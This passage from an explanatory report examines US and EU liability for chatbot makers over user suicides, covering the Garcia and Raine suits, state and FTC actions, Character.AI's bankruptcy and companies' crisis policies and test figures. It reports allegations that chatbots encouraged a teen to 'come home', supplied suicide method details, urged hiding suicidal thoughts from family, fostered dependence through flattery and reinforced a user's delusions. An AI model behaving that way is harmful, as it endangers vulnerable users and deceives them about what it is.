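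Users have reason to expect more from a companion chatbot that calls itself a psychologist, or from a wellness app sold to people under stress. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen might lower those expectations, but two months of attentive replies could easily outweigh it.

### What a safer design would cost

Under *Barker*, a jury can weigh how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost and what users would have lost with it. A hotline banner costs so little that a company without one would struggle to justify leaving it out. Other changes cost enough that false alarms matter.

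Suppose that moving a flagged user to a slower, more careful model costs an extra $1 a week. Doing so for the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show suicidal intent each week would cost about $62 million a year. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the change would be worth making if it prevented five deaths a year. But a classifier with the looser threshold described earlier would flag about 9 million people, which raises the cost to about $470 million and the break-even point to 36 deaths. Having people review all those flags would take about 19,000 staff. At $60,000 each, they would cost $1.1 billion, or the equivalent of 88 deaths. (The $1 and the $60,000 are hypothetical.)

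All three changes could well be justified for a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but nobody has published good evidence of how many deaths any of them would prevent.

A design can also be cheap to build but bad for users, and ending every conversation that mentions suicide might be an example. A plaintiff who argues that the chatbot should have stopped talking needs clinical evidence, and the company will find clinicians who disagree. The law therefore puts most pressure on companies to eliminate replies that nobody defends, such as encouraging suicide or urging a user to hide suicidal thoughts from family. It gives companies much less guidance when competent clinicians might disagree about which of two replies is better.

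Nor does it do much about over-escalation. A person who sees an unnecessary banner has no injury to sue over.

### *Garcia* and the line between an app and its words

The most detailed American ruling on these questions concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and had talked mainly with characters based on *Game of Thrones* and one described as a licensed therapist. His human therapist did not know he was using the app. According to the complaint, in his last exchange with one character, Sewell asked what it would think if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to do so.

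In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, for which a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. She therefore did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

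Character.AI argued that it provided a service, not a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* materials and a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But they have sometimes distinguished ideas from the medium that delivers them. Judge Conway cited a Florida trial court that treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by an injured plaintiff who said it had distracted a driver. She concluded that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

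The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way for users to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. Most of these are easy to separate from what a character said, but crisis behaviour is harder to separate. A missing banner or time limit is plainly part of the app, while the character's invitation to come home looks like expression. Yet the company's training made that kind of sentence more or less likely, and a developer can measure how often its model produces it, whereas a publisher has no comparable control over a novel once the author has written it.

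A company can argue that an order to retrain a model is still an order about speech. Conway didn't resolve this, but she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts accept that reasoning, her distinction between design and speech will exclude few claims, because nearly every chatbot reply depends on some design choice.

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects the characters' output. Courthouse News reports that Character.AI compared the case to earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything.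 She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a choice that a company leaves to an AI system is still a person's expressive choice.

FIRE, a free speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that leaving AI output unprotected would give the government "almost limitless power" over what these systems may tell people. That is a good reason to protect a chatbot's answers about politics or religion, but a weaker reason to rule out every suit over a suicide, because protected speech can still lead to liability in narrow circumstances. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended to help murderers, a concession a chatbot maker would not make.

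Conway also found that Character.AI could owe Sewell a duty of care. She wasn't persuaded by Garcia's argument that the company had a special relationship with him, since it had no physical custody or control of him. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control that risk must take precautions against it, and releasing the app was enough to create this duty. That reasoning avoids much of the difficulty that plaintiffs face under *Tarasoff*.

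The judge allowed the failure-to-warn claim to proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The judge also allowed a claim that the company deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Google and the companies behind an app

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway let the claims against Google proceed on two theories. One was that Google supplied the underlying model as a component and took a substantial part in integrating it into the app. The other was that Google knew of the danger and gave Character.AI substantial help, including specialised computing services. Both theories rested on allegations that Google could have disproved at trial.

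The component theory matters for the wellness app, whose maker rents its model from a larger developer. Under the rule Conway applied, a supplier is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm, or if it helps integrate a sound component in a way that makes the finished product defective. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of apps could probably avoid liability for integration, but it would have more trouble avoiding liability for a defective component if the model itself tended to encourage suicidal users.

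None of this was tested at trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). KEYT reported that the settlements covered *Garcia* and four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that their terms were not immediately available. Legal Newsline dates Conway's order dismissing *Garcia* to 7 January. The parties then had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

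Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case without a verdict. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that early victories like this ruling may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also considers it possible that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". False hope seems more likely in suits about the content of a conversation than in suits about a missing age check.

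### Section 230, suicide and misuse

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It has defeated many suits against social networks, but it is a poor fit for chatbots because the company's own model writes the replies. Neither of the two main arguments in *Garcia* relied on it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that it might not protect AI-generated text, but his remark isn't binding.

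A companion company has a somewhat better case if a user wrote the character, because it could say that the claim to be a psychologist came from "someone else". Garcia anticipated this argument by alleging in the complaint that custom characters depend mostly on the company's programming and training data, which is certainly true of the chatbot's reply at one in the morning.

Companies can also argue that the suicide itself broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court distinguished between defendants who intend to cause serious distress and those who are careless. A careless defendant is normally liable only if the injury left the victim with an uncontrollable impulse to die. A company would point to weeks of planning as evidence that the victim had control. Families can reply that the safeguards were meant to prevent suicide, and that OpenAI publishes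 an estimate of how many users are at risk. Courts may well leave the question of causation to juries.

Misuse is a limited defence because a maker must anticipate foreseeable misuse. Users often tell a chatbot that a question about suicide is for a story, and developers take this into account when they train their models. However, California juries can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault, even under strict liability.

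The terms of service add little to this defence. Courts generally don't let sellers use contract terms to avoid strict liability for personal injury, and minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, claims design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. It also includes claims for unfair business practices and wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets the parents pursue claims Adam could have brought himself. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

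They allege that Adam began by asking ChatGPT for help with homework and came to treat it as his closest confidant. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that it recognised a medical emergency in photographs he sent but continued the conversation.

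The Raines also allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. They say that ChatGPT originally had to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm, but that on 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give such users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The model was still not allowed to encourage self-harm. On 12 February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". In the complaint, they link the second change to a rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

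Those dates match published versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, so the wording should be easy to check. The account of the earlier rule is more doubtful. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to self-harm with supportive language, which doesn't sound like outright refusal. The parties also disagree about motive. The Raines say OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but many clinicians would also tell a listener not to change the subject when someone mentions suicide.

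The earlier rule could still help the family with the risk-benefit test, because OpenAI can't easily argue that a stricter version was technically impossible if it once had one. The family may also be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards to help show that it could have built a safer ChatGPT sooner. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs in strict liability cases to introduce evidence of changes that a manufacturer made after an accident, although the state's evidence rules exclude such evidence in negligence cases.

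OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and getting around its protective measures.

The 100 referrals are relevant to causation because they suggest that Adam knew where to find help and did not want it. They are a weaker defence of the design. If he was having 300 chats a day by the end, 100 referrals over several months appeared in only a small fraction of his chats. A referral is also worth much less if the next reply undermines it. An operator could satisfy the basic referral duty in New York or California with the same 100 messages, and a jury could still find the product defective.

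*Raine* is still pending in San Francisco Superior Court.

### The other suits

Many more people have sued OpenAI since then. In October 2026 the plaintiffs' group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a suit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Many of the California suits are now in the same coordinated proceeding as *Enneking*.

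One federal suit involves violence against another person. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT had apparently told him that his fears were justified. In April 2026 a federal court let the suit proceed. As in *Garcia*, the ruling allows the plaintiffs to try to prove their case but doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused either death.

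| Case | Allegation | Ruling | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app's design led to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | January 2026 |
| Four other Character.AI cases | The app harmed young users | No known finding of liability | January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT's design led to a 16-year-old's suicide | No known finding of liability | None reported |
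| Greenwich deaths | ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | Suit could proceed (April 2026) | None reported |
| Nine state suits against OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about safety, among other claims | No known finding of liability | None reported |

No court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for a user's suicide or violence. The pressure on companies so far has come from legal costs, publicity, settlements and the risk of losing in court. A first verdict would give both sides a much better idea of what a case is worth, and could raise or lower that pressure considerably.

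### The attorneys general and the FTC

Governments have mostly used consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A state that alleges deception has to show that a company misled people about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version of this law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but it may use the answers in a later case.

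Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. As examples of misleading assurances, they cite, among other things, a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say OpenAI did not fulfill, and the age rating it claimed for its app. They also describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent.

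Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The few who are in danger may use it for hours, and the average would barely reflect that.

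A company accused of deception can comply by making its product as safe as it said or by saying less about safety. The second option is cheaper and would do nothing for a suicidal user. A settlement can rule out that option by requiring specific changes, and the states have a recent model. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled the claims of nearly every state. The settlement doesn't bind individual plaintiffs, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026), so families can continue their own suits.

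A similar agreement with OpenAI could set requirements for long conversations or for alerts to parents, which a jury awarding damages can't do. But the eight complaints also cover tax advice, children's data, medical advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so negotiators would have to weigh crisis behaviour against all of these. The states' emphasis on children could also leave adults with little protection.

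### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Meta's settlement was at least 180 times as large as those assets.

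Character.AI blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits probably contributed, but they don't seem to be the main cause, because the company would have been losing money without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Bot Mutiny took these figures from 404 Media, which got them from the chief executive's court declaration.

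Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, and injured people share what remains after secured lenders are paid. A buyer can often acquire the assets free of old claims. But state regulators can usually continue actions to protect public safety, such as Pennsylvania's suit over the character that posed as a psychiatrist, though they can't simply collect money ahead of other creditors.

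A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause has less financial incentive to prevent that harm, even well before it fails. Suppose a start-up with $75 million in assets has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the owners can lose only the $75 million, so their expected loss is $1.5 million. If they thought only about money, they would spend up to $1.5 million a year to remove the risk, although spending up to $10 million would be justified. Companies in this position often sell companion chatbots, while OpenAI and Google can pay large judgments.

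Courts can narrow the gap by holding larger suppliers responsible, as Conway was willing to consider with Google. Legislatures could require insurance, if insurers would sell it. The bankruptcy court can also set conditions on a sale. Bot Mutiny reports that dozens of state attorneys general asked that any sale of Character.AI include terms on child safety, age checks and privacy.

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Character.AI expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and said it would otherwise shut the platform down. A shutdown would remove one risky product, but its users could move to a rival with even less money and no history of lawsuits.

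### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. American courts still disagree on whether it is one. Under the directive, a company is strictly liable for death or personal injury caused by a defect, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user could therefore sue over severe depression caused by a defective chatbot, even without a physical injury.

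A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability it has to keep learning after release. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Companies can't use their terms of service to avoid these rules.

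Chatbot makers can still argue, much as Character.AI did, that a harmful reply is information and not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not liable as the maker of a defective product for printing health advice that injured a reader. But the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas a chatbot's function is to compose replies, so a tendency to compose dangerous ones looks more like a defect in the software.

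The directive covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so today's chatbots initially remain under the older rules. A substantial modification can bring an existing product under the new rules, and replacing the underlying model might well count as one. The maker is also responsible for defects that its updates introduce later. An update like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025, could expose a company to a claim.

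## What companies adopt voluntarily

Most of what a chatbot does when a user is suicidal follows rules that its developer wrote for itself. A crisis policy is voluntary if no statute, insurer or court required it when the company adopted it. The distinction is not always clear, since OpenAI rewrote many of its rules while families were suing it. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to publish a crisis protocol, so a published protocol that looks voluntary may also fulfil a legal duty.

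These commitments take four forms. The first is a published rule for how the model should reply. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* it intended as a guideline for the people who train its models. The second is a product feature, such as a banner or an alert to a parent, which outsiders can check by trying it. The third is a usage policy that binds customers, so an app maker that breaks it can lose access to the model. The fourth is a public promise about the company's own conduct, such as Anthropic's pledge in *Voluntary commitments* to update its usage policy and classifiers regularly.

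The usage policy matters most for the wellness app. Anthropic's policy treats therapy and mental health care as high-risk uses. Customers with such uses must have a qualified professional review the output and must tell users they are dealing with AI. But the high-risk category excludes wellness advice on subjects such as stress and sleep. The app's maker can therefore avoid these requirements the same way it avoids FDA regulation, by claiming only to offer wellness advice.

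### The self-harm rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024) in May 2024. It barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and illustrated the ban with a refusal to list painless methods of suicide. Under a separate passage on supportive conversation, the model was to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, without changing the subject or ending the conversation.

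OpenAI also gave examples of bad replies to a user who says they might kill themselves. In one, the model says it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives the national hotline number. That reply would satisfy the basic referral duty in New York or California, but OpenAI has counted it as a failure under its own rule since 2024.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave its ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm "platform" authority, so neither users nor the developers of other apps can override it. It also required the model to convey that the user is not alone, and to advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent. The Raines say this version weakened ChatGPT's protections. Since the text still contains the flat ban, any loosening must have been in the instructions around it or in how OpenAI trained the model.

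The guidance on supportive conversation has weaker authority, and developers can change it. A wellness app that runs on another company's model could instruct the model to end every conversation that mentions suicide, but could not instruct it to help a user die.

The largest expansion came on 27 October 2025, when OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) extended the rule to delusions and mania, and to users who never say they are suicidal. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should express concern and suggest a crisis line rather than name a hardware store. In another, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep wants a flight to Iceland the next day, and the model should suggest rest and a conversation with someone they trust.

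The rope example shows how much over-escalation OpenAI will accept. Some people who lose their jobs need rope to move house, but they will still get a crisis message. That seems reasonable when the user only has to write one more sentence to explain.

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to help a teenager conceal harm, and should encourage involving parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. An August 2026 update barred the model from using romantic language with teenagers or implying that it has feelings.

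The instruction not to leave the conversation was still in place in October 2025, 17 months after it first appeared. It conflicts with SB 243's reporting rule, which, read literally, favours changing the subject.

### From promises to features

In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could fail and listed its plans. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month and previewed its plans for the next 120 days. It released the controls on 29 September and a retrained model on 3 October.

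Other plans moved more slowly or stalled. OpenAI did not introduce alerts to an adult's chosen contact until May 2026. In August 2025 it had also raised the idea of a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis. Its May 2026 list of safeguards included hotlines, trusted contacts and break reminders, but not the network. The network would probably have been the most expensive item, and it would have brought OpenAI much closer to the licensing and malpractice rules that apply to therapists.

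Protections for teenagers depend on identifying which users are teenagers. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) reported that the company had begun rolling out a model that predicts users' ages. When the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the under-18 version. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that an adult misclassified as a child can verify their age to have the restrictions removed. A child misclassified as an adult, however, has little reason to report the error.

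ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on 18 August 2026, collects these protections in one product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system judges them to be under 18. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, now also include tests of how the models behave with under-18s.

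It is less clear how freely the teen version will discuss suicide. An Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026) is headlined *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing. But the under-18 principles call for early intervention, which is hard to provide without letting the teenager talk. Refusing to discuss suicide might reduce the risk of a harmful reply, but it might also prevent the only disclosure a teenager was prepared to make.

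### What OpenAI's test figures measure

OpenAI reported that the October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its policy. That range combines results for three subjects, each of which OpenAI measured in three ways.

| Subject | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | Compliance on hard automated tests, August to October versions | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
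|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the automated tests fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies. The comparison isn't exact, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in emergencies, so using GPT-4o as the baseline should have made the clinicians' figure larger.

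A likely explanation is that the automated tests measure compliance with OpenAI's own guides, which it also uses to train its models. A model can learn to satisfy a guide faster than it learns to satisfy an experienced psychiatrist. The clinicians' figures are therefore better evidence of how much the replies improved, although OpenAI also recruited the clinicians.

The percentages for real use don't show how many bad replies remain, because OpenAI did not publish the rate it started from. If 10% of replies to suicidal users had been non-compliant (a hypothetical figure), a 65% cut would leave 3.5%. With 1.2 million such users a week and one reply each, that would be 42,000 non-compliant replies a week. Many would be minor lapses, such as a missing phone number, and a few might be dangerous.

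OpenAI's figures also can't be compared to show a trend. In October 2025 the company reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the model improved both times, but not that it is now close to perfect.

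In the May 2026 tests, OpenAI checked whether its new safety notes made ordinary conversations worse, a check that the state reporting rules leave out. It found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and those written without them.

### Anthropic's banner and test rates

Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes a crisis banner that lists hotlines and offers a free safety plan, similar to those clinicians draw up with patients. The plan gives an adult who has already tried a hotline something else to do. Offering the plan also suggests that a general-purpose developer feels less constrained by therapy laws than a small app maker in Illinois might.

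Besides the classifier, Anthropic has internal procedures for handling concerns from user reports or outside referrals. It says it uses evidence-based methods to judge how specific and imminent a suicide risk is, but it doesn't publish what its staff may do after making that judgement.

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reported that in tests, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. It refused 0.075% of harmless requests. In conversations of several turns, it scored 86%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025.

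Anthropic's hardest test used real conversations that users had shared as feedback. Older models had written the earlier replies, and newer models had to take over partway through and correct the course. The newer models succeeded in roughly 70% of cases, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The adult in the test who has spent two months with a companion is much closer to this situation than to the single message. These rates describe Claude in late 2025, and Anthropic has released other models since.

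Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18, so the service has no teen version or parental alerts. Teenagers might still use it. Common Sense Media credits Claude with having built-in crisis resources but recommends that teenagers not use it for emotional support.

### Google, Meta and Character.AI

Google's published guidelines for Gemini rule out instructions for suicide and other self-harm. In April 2026 the company announced a redesigned help panel that lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis line with one touch. The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation, which helps because a person who ignores it at first may want it later. Google also lets children under 13 use Gemini if a parent allows it through Family Link controls.

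Meta has revised its rules for minors several times. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document had permitted the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and deleted those passages. It then said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but could still use its general assistant.

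The episode is a good argument for companies to publish their rules. Meta's staff had approved a standard that few parents would have accepted, and parents learned of it only through a leak.

Character.AI made the most drastic change by ending open-ended chat for under-18s. In October 2024 it had announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline when they type certain phrases. A year later it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and on 25 November 2025 it removed the feature for them, though they could still make videos and stories with its characters. It enforced the ban with its own age-prediction model and outside age checks.

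Barring a vulnerable group from a product is more reliable than trying to make every reply safe. It was also costly for a company that depended on long conversations, though fewer than a tenth of its users had said they were under 18. The policy doesn't protect adults who confide in the psychologist character, and a teenager cut off in the middle of a crisis may turn to another app.

### Commercial pressure and reversals

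Users often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users attached to the older model protested. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but kept the model available to outside developers.

For more than three of those months, OpenAI offered GPT-4o even though its own clinicians had rated that model's replies to suicidal users as much worse than GPT-5's. Its defence is that from September 2025 its system sent the most sensitive messages, one at a time, to another model. This annoyed users too, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged their "strong reactions" in a public statement reproduced by Willison (2025). OpenAI continued the practice despite the risk of losing users, which is some evidence that it will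 accept a commercial cost for safety.

Companies still face pressure to make chatbots warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* contrasts the October 2025 update with the company's earlier effort to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of its main model more conversational. Warmth can help a suicidal person keep talking, so such a change isn't necessarily harmful. But a company that tests mainly for user preference may not notice when its model starts flattering users.

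Companies can also loosen their content rules. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, that it had now mitigated the serious problems, and that it would relax the restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI published the test results that were supposed to support this two weeks after his post. The launch was then delayed past December.

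Companies sometimes change their models by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time one of its reasoning models spent on each answer because users preferred faster replies, and unintentionally reduced a setting meant for harder problems. It corrected the mistake about three weeks later. Nothing suggests that this affected anyone in crisis, but a similar mistake in a classifier's threshold could, and outsiders would have no way to detect it.

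### The case for voluntary policy

The clearest advantage of voluntary changes is that companies can make them faster than any legislature could respond. OpenAI deployed a retrained model 38 days after its August 2025 post, before California's governor had signed SB 243. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of another model in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. However, OpenAI was also free to bring back GPT-4o within days. A law that set a minimum standard would not have prevented the company from exceeding it.

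Voluntary policies also apply across borders. Twelve US states have laws on companion chatbots, but a change to ChatGPT's training affects users in every state and in countries whose governments have no plans to regulate. The benefit varies by location because how much a hotline number helps depends on the local service. As of August 2025, OpenAI had begun adapting its crisis resources only for the United States and Europe.

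Companies know things about their chatbots and users that legislators don't. Only OpenAI could estimate how many of its users show suicidal intent, or discover from its own traffic that safeguards weaken in long conversations. This is a strong reason to involve companies in writing the rules, but a weaker one for leaving the rules to them, because a legislature can require companies to disclose what they know. SB 1119 begins to do this with its audits.

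Finally, the policies contain detail that no statute has. Legislators could hardly write the rope example into law, and if they did, a court might apply it to cases it didn't fit. But this detail helps users only when the model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for how models behave, and the company has always presented it as a description of intended behaviour, not a guarantee.

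### Objections

Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves for long. Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) welcomed OpenAI's August 2025 commitments but questioned their sincerity, citing the company's record of putting profit before safety. Sincerity is hard to judge from outside, so it is more useful to examine how the policies are structured.

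A company that writes its own test also decides what counts as passing and when to publish. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared 24 days after the model it described reached users. Still, the companies seem to be making an honest attempt to find failures, since they published a 27% compliance rate and a 36% success rate, although these were for models they were replacing. But nobody else can run the tests, and each company uses different conversations, graders and definitions of a good reply, so a reader can't compare Claude's 86% with ChatGPT's 91%.

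A company that breaks its own voluntary policy faces no set penalty. Lawsuits and bad publicity would probably still punish OpenAI, but they are much less likely to punish a small companion app that few journalists have heard of. The company behind such an app may publish no policy at all, and may attract users who leave a stricter rival. The lack of policies at some companies seems a more serious problem than the lack of fines, because the companies most willing to write detailed rules do not necessarily make the most dangerous products.

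Companies can also reverse these policies. That helps when a rule turns out to be wrong, and clinicians disagree enough that some of these rules surely are. A sensible compromise would let companies change their rules freely but require them to announce each change and publish test results first. OpenAI already does part of this by keeping dated versions of the Model Spec.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

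A voluntary promise can support a deception claim as soon as the company makes it publicly. The FTC asks whether the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and doesn't have to prove intent, so the wording matters a great deal.

OpenAI's statements about Trusted Contact differ in how easily a regulator could test them. It says that every notification "undergoes trained human review before it is sent". That is a factual claim, and a regulator could use the company's records to prove it false if the system sent alerts that nobody had read. OpenAI also says it strives to review cases in under an hour. Occasional delays wouldn't make that statement deceptive, but it might be deceptive if the company knew that reviews usually took a day. Its claim that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" is the hardest to test, because a regulator would need internal documents to disprove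 it.

Publishing numbers carries its own risk, because the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim of a 65% reduction based on careless measurement could be deceptive even if the company believed it.

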